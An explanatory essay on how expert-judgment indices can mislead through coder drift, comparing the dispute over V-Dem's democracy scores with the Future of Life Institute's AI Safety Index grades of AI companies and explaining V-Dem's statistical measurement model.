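# Expert-judgment indices of AI risk: lessons from the dispute over measuring democracy

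## What expert-judgment indices measure and how their scores can mislead

An expert-judgment index is a score that summarizes a group of experts' judgments of something no instrument can measure, such as how free a country's press is, how independent its courts are, or how carefully a company tests a dangerous product. Political scientists have built such indices of democracy for decades. More recently, several organizations have used the method to grade the companies that build the most capable AI systems or to rate the danger those systems pose to society.

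People notice these scores most when they change. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), a report card from a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, gave Elon Musk's company xAI a D, or 1.23 on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4 (an A). A year later, the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI an F and ranked it seventh, down from fourth. The F could mean that xAI got worse or that the graders got stricter.

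Among the other companies, Anthropic kept its C+, OpenAI kept its C, and Google DeepMind rose from a C- to a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). If the whole panel had simply become stricter, those grades should have fallen too. But the same reviewers said that all three companies, and Meta, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development near dangerous thresholds. So either the three improved enough in other areas to offset this, or the reviewers graded them more leniently than before. Steady grades, like falling ones, can therefore result from a change in standards.

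### Three coders and two companies

An index is a single score that combines several indicators, each of which is one question or measure. Each dated release of an index is an edition. The experts who give the ratings are called coders, though projects also call them country experts, reviewers or panelists.

Suppose three coders, Ruth, Tomas and Ines, grade two invented companies, Alder and Birch, on the quality of their risk assessment. That quality is the latent trait, which the grade is meant to measure but nobody observes directly. Suppose also that it runs from 0 to 100, with Alder at 65 and Birch at 45. The coders don't see these numbers. They read documents, form an impression and turn it into a letter grade. The point on the trait at which a coder moves from one grade to the next is a threshold, and coders put their thresholds in different places. Ruth gives a B from 60 upward, Tomas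 from 70 and Ines from 50.

| | Ruth | Tomas | Ines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality for a D, C, B, A (first edition) | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 30, 50, 70, 90 | 10, 30, 50, 70 | |
| Alder, first edition | B | C | B | 2.67 |
| Birch, first edition | C | D | C | 1.67 |
| Alder, second edition | C | D | C | 1.67 |
| Birch, second edition | D | F | D | 0.67 |

Neither company changes anything between the two editions. All three coders have spent the year reading about AI accidents, and each now requires 20 more points for any given grade, so both companies' averages fall by a full letter.

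Every letter grade would be the same if the thresholds had stayed fixed and both companies had gotten worse by 20 points, Alder to 45 and Birch to 25. A grade depends only on where the company stands relative to the coder's thresholds, so the grades alone can't show whether the companies got worse or the coders became stricter. A change over time in the standards coders apply is called coder drift. When all the coders' standards move in the same direction at the same time, as in the first scenario, the drift is called a common shift.

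### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Coders go wrong in less troubling ways as well. Ruth might skim an appendix and take Birch for a 38, which earns it a D from her and pulls its first-edition average down from 1.67 to 1.33. That is random error. A coder whose ratings follow the latent trait closely, with few slips of this kind, has high reliability. Averaging works well here because slips in opposite directions cancel. If the slips are independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of coders: where each coder is typically off by one grade, an average of three is off by about 0.58 of a grade, five by 0.45 and seven by 0.38. (Independence matters. If everyone skims the same appendix, nothing cancels.)

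Unlike a slip, Tomas's strictness affects every grade he gives. If the same people grade every company in every edition, he lowers all the average scores together and the comparisons still hold. But if someone as lenient as Ines replaces him, Alder's score rises from 2.67 to 3.00 even though the company has done nothing differently. Scores also mislead when graders divide the work. If only Tomas grades Alder and only Ines grades Birch, both companies get a C, which hides the 20-point gap between them. Democracy projects face this problem constantly, since few people know enough to rate both Bolivia and Benin. Much of the projects' statistical methods exist to deal with it.

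Averaging does not reduce an error that all the coders share. If each of three coders is 20 points too strict, their average is too, and so is the average of a thousand such coders. The larger panel is worse in one respect, because random error shrinks as the panel grows. The stated margin of uncertainty therefore narrows, and readers become more confident in a number that is still 20 points off.

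The ranking still holds if the panel becomes uniformly harsher. Alder leads Birch by exactly one grade in both editions, so "Alder is better than Birch" is a much safer reading of the table than "both companies declined". Such comparisons are less safe near the floor, because a company that already has an F cannot fall any further. A uniform shift therefore cannot by itself explain xAI's slide down the table. The panel would have had to become harsher toward xAI in particular.

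A shift can happen even when coders are careful and not biased in any ordinary sense. Better reporting may expose misconduct that would once have stayed hidden, so coders see more of it even though companies or governments commit no more than before. A gloomy public mood may also affect how everyone reads ambiguous cases.

### The democracy projects and their quarrel

The dispute centres on Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). But an average of only 5.1 experts cover any one theme, such as the judiciary or the media, in a given country, according to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026).

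Those experts answer narrow questions rather than grading "democracy" as a whole. The questions mostly use ordinal scales, which put answers in order without fixing the distance between them. One question is about election violence by people outside the government. A 0 means widespread violence with many deaths or refugees, a 4 means none, and a 2, labelled "somewhat", means limited outbursts for a day or two in a small part of the country. Such descriptions are meant to keep the thresholds consistent between experts. They help, but Coppedge and colleagues accept that one expert's "somewhat" may still be another's "not really".

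Indices use experts because some questions can't be answered by looking up a fact. The V-Dem Institute's *V-Dem Methodology* gives an example. Anyone can look up whether a legislature has the legal right to investigate the executive, but it takes someone who knows the country to say whether it actually does so.

Two older projects come up throughout the debate. Freedom House, an American non-profit, brings expert analysts together each year to agree on scores for political rights and civil liberties. Polity is an academic dataset that places countries on a scale from autocracy to democracy. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues list both, along with V-Dem, among the projects that have found an apparent global decline in democracy, although Polity's worldwide average does not fall in data through 2018. They note that all three rely partly on subjective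 indicators, which raters' shared beliefs could in principle distort.

The dispute began when Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, set aside expert scores and examined countable indicators, which qualified observers would code nearly alike, such as whether an incumbent lost an election. They found little evidence of worldwide democratic decline over the past decade. They considered two explanations for the mismatch with the expert scores. Coders may have become more pessimistic, or leaders may have turned to subtler methods that don't affect the countable indicators. Little and Meng grant that democracy may be eroding in ways only judgment can detect, but argue that the existing evidence does not justify concluding that it is.

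Knutsen, Marquardt and other V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. Part of their reply is about definitions, since a measure built around elections will miss an elected leader who slowly weakens the courts and the press, which many scholars regard as the usual route to backsliding today. They also tested whether the expert coders had grown more pessimistic and found no evidence of it. They think such a shift is unlikely anyway, because most of the experts would have to become gloomier and let that affect their answers to many separate, specific questions about countries they know well. This is a reasonable argument that a large shift is unlikely, but it does not rule one out. They also concede the central point, that V-Dem's statistical model would probably be unable to adjust if all the experts on a country became stricter in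 unison for some years.

The academic project Democratic Erosion (2025) notes in its guide to the available measures that subjective measures have more potential for bias, while more objective ones may miss aspects of erosion that are hard to measure, so neither kind is better by default. The word "objective" is itself disputed, and "countable" is a more modest term. In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, the philosopher Crasnow (2025) uses the dispute over measuring democracy as a case study and distinguishes three aspects of objectivity.

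### What hangs on the answer

Large claims rest on V-Dem's scores. Nord and colleagues report that democracy for the average person worldwide has fallen back to its 1978 level. They count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's population living in autocracies and 44 countries becoming more autocratic. They also write that the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. The Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. The US score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st.

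In a commentary at the back of Nord and colleagues' report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call some of its conclusions overstated. They point out that the world average on the same index, counting each country equally, slipped only from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025, and that 175 of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change. They stand by the data but object to how the report summarises it, for example by weighting countries by population.

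Sudden, worldwide coder drift is a poor explanation for the American fall. If experts everywhere had become markedly stricter in 2025, the world average should have dropped noticeably, but it hardly moved. A slow shift over a decade would be harder to detect. A local shift is also harder to rule out, because most experts rate a single country, and a change of mood among those who rate the United States might not affect other countries' scores.

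The fall in the American score rests on expert judgment. The two parts of V-Dem's electoral index that need no expert opinion, the share of adults with the vote and the way officials come to office, did not change. The rating for congressional oversight of the executive, which V-Dem needs experts to judge, fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025 on a scale from 0 to 4. Nord and colleagues support the ratings with events that anyone can check, including 225 executive orders in 2025 compared with 49 laws passed by Congress. Such facts make it hard to believe that nothing happened, but they cannot show that the rating should have fallen by 1.8 points rather than, say, 1.

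### Two things an AI index can rate

All of this applies to indices of AI, which come in two kinds that are easy to confuse. Some rate a company's safety practices, such as its testing, security and emergency planning. Others rate the risk AI poses to society as a whole. Safety practices can improve while that risk grows, for example if every company tests its models more carefully than last year but the models have become much more capable.

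Rating companies' safety practices takes judgment for the same reason that rating legislatures does. Anybody can check whether a company has published a safety framework, which says what dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, but someone has to judge whether that framework would stop a profitable release. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that companies were publishing fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. A simple count of frameworks would have recorded progress without showing these gaps.

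Rating the level of risk takes judgment for a different reason. Researchers can count incidents that have already happened, but the outcomes that worry people most, such as humans losing control of an AI system, would be unprecedented catastrophes, so there is no past rate to extrapolate from. A coder has to weigh what the systems can do, who has access to them and how good the defences are, and then guess how these will combine.

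Rapid changes in AI make it hard to tell whether coders' standards have drifted, a problem that democracy indices have only in a milder form. Suppose Alder runs the same tests two years in a row while its models become far more capable of doing harm. If the latent trait is how thorough the tests are, Alder's grade should stay the same, and a coder who lowers it has drifted. If the trait is whether the tests are adequate for the systems Alder now sells, the grade should fall, and a coder who leaves it unchanged has drifted. The Future of Life Institute has its reviewers grade against "absolute performance standards", which could mean either. Until an index specifies which trait it grades, even a perfect record of its coders' thinking could not show whether their standards had changed.

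## How published indices grade AI companies

The effect of that ambiguity depends on how much of a grade each reviewer decides alone. Reviewers decide nearly all of each grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Summer 2026 edition came out in July and was still the latest on the institute's website in early December 2026.

### From evidence to a letter

Staff at the institute choose companies mainly by how capable their models are on a public leaderboard, and they include at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. For Summer 2026 they chose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French company Mistral. They then gathered evidence on 37 indicators, grouped into six domains.

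| Domain | Indicators | One of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Can unaffiliated experts test a model before its release? |
| Current Harms | 9 | How well do the company's models score on safety benchmarks? |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Does the company turn its tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds? |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Does it have a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities? |
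| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Does its legal structure put safety ahead of profit? |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Does it publish the standing instructions it gives its models? |

Most of the evidence comes from what companies publish, such as the system cards (technical reports) that accompany new models. Staff add news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey about things companies rarely disclose, such as how they treat whistleblowers and how they test models before using them internally. Five of the nine companies answered the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, and admits it cannot verify what companies say about themselves.

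The reviewers receive grading sheets that set out the facts on each indicator for each company. The seven reviewers in Summer 2026 were six academics and the head of Encode, an advocacy group. Each reviewer reads the sheets for the domains they know best and gives every company one letter grade for the whole domain, rather than scoring the 37 indicators individually. The institute sets no weights within a domain, so one reviewer may treat the lack of human uplift trials (experiments that measure how much an AI system helps people do harm) as decisive, while another cares more about whether the company pays outsiders to find flaws. Reviewers may explain their grades in writing. The institute quotes some of these explanations without names and keeps the individual grades confidential.

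On the scale from 0 to 4, an A- counts as 3.7, a B+ as 3.3 and so on down to 0.7 for a D-. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. In the previous edition, Winter 2025, Anthropic's domain scores were 3.18, 2.43, 2.65, 1.22, 2.82 and 3.74, which average 2.67. Because the domains are weighted equally, the four indicators of Existential Safety together count as much as the ten of Information Sharing.

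The institute appears to convert each score to the highest letter whose value the score reaches. That rule fits all 65 pairs of scores and letters in the last two scorecards. Under this rule, Anthropic's 2.67 earned a C+ because a B- begins at 2.7, and an F covers every score below 0.7. The scale has no grade between a D- and an F, so a reviewer who moves a company from one to the other changes its average about twice as much as a reviewer who moves a company from a B to a B-.

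### Letters that turn on small differences

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave numerical scores for Winter 2025, so one can compare the two latest editions directly.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
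| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 (F) | |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C when its score dropped by 0.03, while Alibaba kept its D- despite a drop of 0.11. OpenAI also had a C in Summer 2025, so its grade looks steady over the year despite the C+ in between. The difference between a C+ and a C is so slight that the Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI both, one in the text of its report and the other in the scorecard.

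A few slightly lower grades could reduce OpenAI's score by 0.03. If three reviewers graded each domain, the score averages 18 grades, and lowering two of them from a B to a B- would be enough. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, about four of the 42 grades would have to fall by that much.

The institute prints its scores to two decimals with no margin of uncertainty. If five reviewers grade every domain and each grade is typically off by half a point, independently of the others, then an overall score is typically off by 0.09 and the change between two editions by 0.13. The half point is a guess, but if it is right, the changes for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba are no larger than random error would produce. Those for Meta and Z.ai are a little under twice the typical error, which is suggestive at best. The falls of xAI and DeepSeek are about four times the typical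 error, so random error probably isn't the only cause.

Small changes in score could also reorder the rankings. In Winter 2025, the scores for fourth and eighth place differed by only 0.19, and Meta, in sixth, was 0.07 behind xAI, in fourth. Meta's rise to fourth in 2026 is more secure because it leads Z.ai by 0.44, but Z.ai leads Alibaba by only 0.01.

An overall score can also stay steady while domain grades change. Anthropic's overall score barely changed, even though its letter grade rose in four of the six domains and fell in the other two, Risk Assessment and Information Sharing.

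### What else changed between editions

A fall in a company's score is evidence about the company only if the rest of the process stayed the same, and much of this index's process changes with each edition. According to the Future of Life Institute, the first edition had seven reviewers and six companies, and the second had six reviewers and seven companies. Winter 2025 had eight of each. The United Nations University dates the first edition to December 11, 2024. Anthropic received the highest grade in that edition, a C.

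Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute kept all 35 indicators and added two under Current Harms, one on serious safety incidents and how companies respond to them, and the other on the military use of AI. It had made larger changes for Winter 2025, when it dropped two one-off tests of how well models resist attack because nobody could repeat them on newer models. It also added a set of benchmarks from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and three indicators on voluntary commitments that winter.

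The panel changed more than the 2026 report suggests. The Future of Life Institute describes it as largely unchanged and welcomes one new member, Robert Trager of Oxford, but the two membership lists show that Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, left. Nobody outside the institute knows whether they graded more or less strictly than the others. If one of five reviewers in a domain graded a full point higher than the others, and someone as strict as the others took over, the domain score would fall by 0.2 and the overall score by 0.03, as much as OpenAI's fell.

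The reviewers also received different background material. The Winter 2025 sheets set each domain beside the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For Summer 2026 the institute added laws from California, New York and Illinois. The Illinois law requires independent audits. The institute told reviewers that this material was context, not a grading standard. Reviewers who have just read that a state now requires something may still be less impressed by a company that does it voluntarily, or harder on one that doesn't do it, which would produce a common shift in their grades.

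The survey matters most for xAI. The company's F could mean that it got worse or that the graders got stricter, but it could also mean that reviewers had less information. In late 2025 xAI had no public whistleblowing policy, but it described its internal one in its survey answers, including who investigates complaints and how it protects people who make them. Reviewers gave it a D for Governance and Accountability. In 2026 xAI did not answer the survey, and its grade in that domain fell to an F, though its policy may not have changed.

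The published letter grades limit how much of xAI's fall the missing survey could explain. xAI's F in Governance means its score there fell from 1.20 to below 0.7. Its D in Information Sharing, where answering the survey is itself an indicator, means a fall from 2.20 to between 1.0 and 1.3. Together these two domains account for between 45% and 76% of xAI's overall decline. Not all of that is due to the missing survey, and reviewers had other complaints, including "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment.

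Meta, by contrast, answered the survey in 2026 after declining in 2025, and it was the only company whose overall score rose. The scores of the two companies that switched between answering and declining therefore changed as one would expect if disclosure drives the grades. But these are only two cases, and DeepSeek's score fell the most even though it answered in neither year. The institute acknowledges that reviewers can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice.

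### What outsiders can learn about the graders

In at least some domains, most letter grades did not fall, though they should have if the whole panel had become stricter in every domain. Among the eight companies in both editions, the grades moved as follows.

| Domain | Rose | Stayed | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Current Harms | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety Frameworks | 3 | 3 | 2 |
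| Existential Safety | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Governance and Accountability | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Information Sharing | 2 | 0 | 6 |

This counts against a single common shift across the index. It does not count against a shift in particular domains, because different reviewers grade different domains. (The six unchanged letters in Existential Safety say little either way, since five of those companies already had an F.)

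The institute used the same six indicators for Risk Assessment in both editions, and reviewers' main complaints hardly changed. In Winter 2025 they noted that no company had run human uplift trials or obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, and in Summer 2026 that no company had run uplift trials on its flagship model and almost none had obtained an independent review. Yet Anthropic's score fell from 3.18 to below 2.7, and OpenAI's from 3.00 to below 2.7, although two reviewers singled out OpenAI's assessment as the broadest in the industry.

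DeepSeek and Alibaba seem to have had almost no risk assessment to show reviewers in either 2025 or 2026, yet their grades in that category fell from a D to an F. Each scored exactly 1.00 in the 2025 edition, after which the Future of Life Institute advised both to set up and publish a basic risk-assessment process, including system cards and elementary tests of their models. In 2026 the sheets recorded that neither company mentioned any tests for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, and reviewers found little or nothing to assess.

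That looks like coder drift, but only if the trait being measured is the quality of the testing. If the trait is whether the testing is adequate to the danger, the lower grade was correct, because AI systems had become far more capable by mid-2026. The institute's report opens with an Anthropic model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws. The institute defines the trait as "the rigor and comprehensiveness" of a company's risk assessment, which fits the first reading better but doesn't rule out the second.

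Cumming (2025) announced the Winter 2025 edition for the institute in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, and wrote that Current Harms scores were well down on earlier editions, largely because of harmful incidents involving ChatGPT. But none of the domain's seven indicators then recorded incidents. Four were benchmarks, and the others covered watermarking, privacy and protection against tampering. The institute added an indicator for incidents only in 2026. If Cumming's explanation is right, reviewers had begun to count incidents before they were on the list. They had good reason to, since the alleged harms included suicides, but part of the 2025 fall would then have come from a change in what the grade covered. After the institute added the indicator, OpenAI's grade in the domain rose from a C- to a C.

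Each numerical domain score from 2025 is an average of a few letter grades, so its decimals limit how many reviewers could have contributed. All eight scores in Current Harms (2.43, 1.77, 2.10, 0.57, 1.00, 1.33, 1.67 and 1.43) match a sum of grades divided by three, which suggests three reviewers, the minimum the institute accepted at the time. The scores for Governance fit five reviewers and those for Existential Safety fit six. With only three reviewers, one reviewer changing a grade by a full letter moves the domain score by 0.33 and the company's overall score by 0.06. The same calculation isn't possible for Summer 2026 because the results section gives only letters for the domains, and the institute does not repeat the minimum of three.

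These are only hints, and to test for drift properly an outsider would need to compare each reviewer's grades for the same company in both editions. Six of the seven reviewers in 2026 had also served in 2025, so the institute already has the records. It could publish the grades by domain, with codes in place of names, so that readers could see whether the returning reviewers had become stricter and how much they disagreed with one another. With so small a panel, though, readers might guess which reviewer gave which grades. The institute currently publishes no statistic on agreement between reviewers.

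The written comments suggest that reviewers disagree, at least about how to treat missing information. They had almost no information on how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat employees who raise concerns. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation at these companies. All three got an F in Governance. Reviewers who read missing evidence as a bad sign have different thresholds from those who read it as neutral, so a change in the mix of reviewers would change the scores of every secretive company.

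The institute has published the grading sheets from both editions, which allows a strong test of why DeepSeek's risk assessment grade fell by a letter in 2026. A researcher could remove the dates and company names as far as possible, shuffle the sheets and give them to new graders. If the new graders also grade the 2026 sheet a letter lower, the evidence itself got worse. If they don't, the original panel's standards probably changed. Disguising the companies would be difficult, because a detailed description of a model's tests makes its maker easy to identify.

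### Narrower questions

Some projects leave less room for judgment by covering a narrower subject. SaferAI, a non-profit that specializes in managing AI risk, rates only companies' published safety frameworks. It divides them into four areas: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets thresholds, what it does to reduce them, and who is responsible. The Future of Life Institute borrows these areas for its Safety Frameworks domain and in 2026 also used evidence from SaferAI, though the Institute's own reviewers did the grading. This overlap limits what anyone can conclude when the two ratings agree. If both rank Anthropic above xAI, the reason could be that they rely on the same reading of the same documents.

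AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates what companies do to avert catastrophic risks. The institute uses the site's list of companies' safety research as evidence for the Existential Safety domain. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, so the institute's staff had to find almost nine months of newer research themselves for the Summer 2026 edition, compared with less than two months for the previous edition. A company's research record could therefore look fuller or thinner only because different people had searched for it.

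The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, is narrower still. Its first two editions, in October 2023 and May 2024, measured how much developers disclose about their models. Disclosure is easy to check, but a company can disclose a lot and still be unsafe. For example, reviewers for the AI Safety Index found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but lowered Meta's grade because the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and had suppressed dissent in other cases.

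At least nine of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators are narrow questions of this kind, which need little judgment. Four are results on safety benchmarks. The other five record whether a company has reported to the G7's AI process, signed the EU code of practice, joined the safety commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, answered the institute's survey and endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. Even these can be hard to code as a yes or a no. In 2025, for example, xAI had signed the EU code's chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright.

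Reviewers combine such facts with all the other evidence into one letter grade, so readers can't see how much of the grade rests on them. A panel could become stricter while every benchmark result and signature stayed the same, and the scorecard would show only the lower grade. The institute could score the nine indicators separately by a published rule, which would give readers a consistent measure to compare with the rest. Those scores would be a poor substitute for the whole index, though. Reviewers warned in 2025 that benchmarks are narrow and that companies sometimes game them, and signatures require little of a company. The institute's website also lists ways each company could raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". The list is sensible for a project meant to get companies to improve, but a company that follows it may raise its score by more than it raises its safety.

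### Objections to the panel and the rubric

Axios points to the Future of Life Institute's panel as well as its campaigning. The panel includes several researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI, among them Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. The institute says it picked reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but concedes that their backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments". These claims are compatible because a reviewer may have no financial stake in a company and still expect the worst of it.

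This objection applies more to the level of the grades than to changes in them. A consistently worried panel will give low marks in every edition, but it will still notice when a company improves. The top grade of C+ is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and the absence of any A reflects the panel's thresholds as much as the industry's performance.

Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators also concern the institute's own projects, the survey and the superintelligence statement. The statement, which the institute issued in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company can lose credit for disagreeing with the people who grade it. The effect is probably small, because these are two indicators in one of six domains and reviewers may ignore them. But they measure agreement with the institute's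 policies more than they measure openness, and the index would lose little without them.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalizes companies that release their models openly. Anyone can download and run Mistral's models, and the company argues that customers can then add the safety controls they need, under independent scrutiny. The objection has some merit. One indicator covers whether a company stops people from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which is very hard to prevent once the model is on someone else's computer. In 2025 two reviewers also questioned whether releasing such models does more harm than good. But openness does not explain most of Mistral's result. A company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework and answer a survey, and Mistral had done neither.

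Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, defends the index partly by pointing to its effects. He told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and that companies which once had little or no interest in it now take part, which "shows that they care". More companies answer the survey than at the start, but the number did not grow between 2025, when five of eight answered, and 2026, when five of nine did.

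Companies can influence the evidence only through the survey, though the institute also invites corrections by email. Its published method has no stage for companies to see and contest their draft grades. Such a stage would catch factual mistakes, such as an overlooked policy, before they reached the scorecard. It would also let companies press for higher marks, and those with large policy teams would press hardest. The institute could avoid much of this pressure by letting companies check the grading sheets but not discuss the grades.

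## What a statistical model of the coders can and cannot correct

The Future of Life Institute averages its reviewers' grades, so a careless reviewer counts as much as a careful one. V-Dem instead uses a measurement model that estimates each coder's strictness and reliability from the whole pattern of ratings, then adjusts for both. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) contains the equations and code, so anyone with the ratings could rebuild the model. It belongs to item response theory, a family of methods best known from educational testing, where they are used to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of the questions.

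### From a perception to a grade

V-Dem fits the model to one indicator at a time. Call the latent trait z, for example how free a country was from political killings in a given year. A coder can't observe z but forms a perception of it, x, which includes an error, e:

x = z + e

The errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Their standard deviation, σ, differs from coder to coder. The coder compares x with a personal set of thresholds, τ₁, τ₂ and so on, and gives grade k if x lies above τₖ₋₁ but no higher than τₖ. The lowest grade has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit. The probability of grade k is therefore the probability that the error carries x into that interval:

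Pr(grade k) = Φ((τₖ − z)/σ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − z)/σ)

Here Φ(a) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a.

Suppose Alder's true quality is 65 and the two invented coders who graded it, Ruth and Tomas, are each typically off by 10 points. Ruth gives a B to companies she judges to be between 60 and 80, so her chance of giving Alder a B is Φ(1.5) − Φ(−0.5), or 62%. Tomas gives a B only between 70 and 90, so his chance is 30%, and he is more likely to give a C. If Tomas also grades many other companies lower than Ruth does, the model will attribute the gap to his thresholds rather than to error.

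Pemstein and colleagues mostly use an equivalent form of the equation, with β = 1/σ and γ = τ/σ:

Pr(grade k) = Φ(γₖ − βz) − Φ(γₖ₋₁ − βz)

The coder's reliability is β. When it is close to zero, the trait hardly affects the coder's grades, which are then mostly noise.

### Priors and bridges

Ratings from about five coders per country can't determine all these unknowns, so V-Dem gives each one a prior, a range of plausible values that the ratings can narrow or shift. All the priors are normal distributions.

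| Unknown | Centre of the prior | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| A coder's reliability, β | 1 (values below 0 excluded) | 1 |
| A coder's threshold, γₖ | Average for coders of the same country | 0.2 |
| A country's average threshold | World average | 0.2 |
| The world average threshold | 0 | 6 |
| The latent trait, z | Standardized average rating | 1 |

A footnote in the working paper describes the 0.2 as a variance, but the code uses it as a standard deviation, and anyone rebuilding the model should follow the code. Excluding negative values of β means assuming that no coder systematically gives better grades to worse cases.

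The priors on the thresholds are hierarchical, with coders' thresholds clustered around their country's average and country averages clustered around the world's. This helps because most V-Dem coders rate only one country, so their ratings show which of Bolivia's coders are stricter than others, but not whether Bolivia's coders as a group are stricter than Benin's.

Bridging supplies that comparison. If Ines, who gave Birch a C, also grades Alder and gives it a B where Tomas gave a C, she is probably more lenient than he is, so her C for Birch probably indicates a lower level than his C for Alder. V-Dem has some coders rate a second country over a long period, and others rate several countries for a single year, usually 2012. Since 2016 it has also asked coders to rate anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented cases. Through the hierarchical priors, these comparisons also inform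 the model's estimates for coders who rated only their own country.

Shared coders link countries unevenly. Marquardt and Pemstein (2018), in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, examined V-Dem's question on political killings and found that the typical country was linked to 22 others. But 11% of countries had links to five or fewer, and about 4% had none.

Where links are scarce, the estimates depend heavily on the prior on z. To centre the prior for a case, V-Dem averages the raw ratings, giving more weight to coders who say they are more confident, then subtracts the average across all cases and divides by the standard deviation. If a country's average rating is 3, the overall average is 2.4 and the standard deviation is 1.2, the prior is centred on 0.5. In effect, V-Dem starts by assuming that all coders share the same thresholds and drops the assumption where the ratings contradict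 it.

V-Dem got odd results when it tried a prior centred on zero for every country, which would look more neutral. The Netherlands' estimated freedom from political killings dropped in 2013 and 2014, the only period in which every coder agreed that there were none. Some coders had left by then, and because there were fewer ratings, the prior pulled the estimate harder toward the middle of the scale.

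### Why sixty quiet years count once

V-Dem's coders typically rate more than a century of a country's history, and they seldom judge each year separately. The coding website lets them drag one rating across decades, so any error in that rating is repeated in every year it covers.

Suppose five coders give a northern European country the top rating for 60 years. A model that counted each year separately would treat this as 60 rounds of perfect agreement, estimate that the coders were extraordinarily reliable, and make the margins of uncertainty far too narrow. V-Dem therefore treats any stretch in which none of a country's coders changes a rating as a single observation. Pemstein and colleagues think this is probably too cautious, since coders may have judged some decades separately, but they prefer margins that are too wide to ones that are too narrow. The rule also assumes that coders who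 rated only part of a stretch would have given the same rating throughout.

V-Dem also tried tying each year's score to the year before, on the grounds that institutions change slowly, but this smoothed away real upheavals. Every coder had put Germany in the lowest category for freedom from political killings during the Holocaust, but the country's high post-war ratings pulled the estimates for those years well above that category.

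V-Dem estimates all the unknowns together by simulation. It makes four runs of at least 10,000 steps each, drawing sets of values in proportion to how well they fit both the ratings and the priors. It discards the first tenth of each run, because those draws still depend on the starting point, and thins the rest to 1,800 draws in total. The published score is the median of these draws, and the usual margin is the narrowest range that holds 68% of them.

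### How reliability changes the estimate

The effect of β is easiest to see if the coders' perceptions are treated as known, though in practice the model infers them from the grades and thresholds. In this example, the prior is centred on 0. One coder has a reliability of 2 and perceives −1, and another has a reliability of 0.5 and perceives +1. The plain average of their perceptions is 0.

Since σ = 1/β, the variance of a coder's errors is 1/β², which is 0.25 for the first coder and 4 for the second. To combine the evidence, multiply the bell curve of the prior by the bell curve around each perception. The logarithm of a bell curve is a squared distance divided by its variance (times −½), and multiplying curves adds their logarithms. The most probable z is therefore the one that makes this sum smallest:

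z² + 4(z + 1)² + 0.25(z − 1)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 10.5z + 7.5 = 0, so z is about −0.71. For any number of coders, with the prior centred on m, the same steps give

estimate = (m + Σβ²x) / (1 + Σβ²)

and a variance of 1/(1 + Σβ²). The weights here are 4 and 0.25, so the reliable coder counts 16 times as much as the unreliable one.

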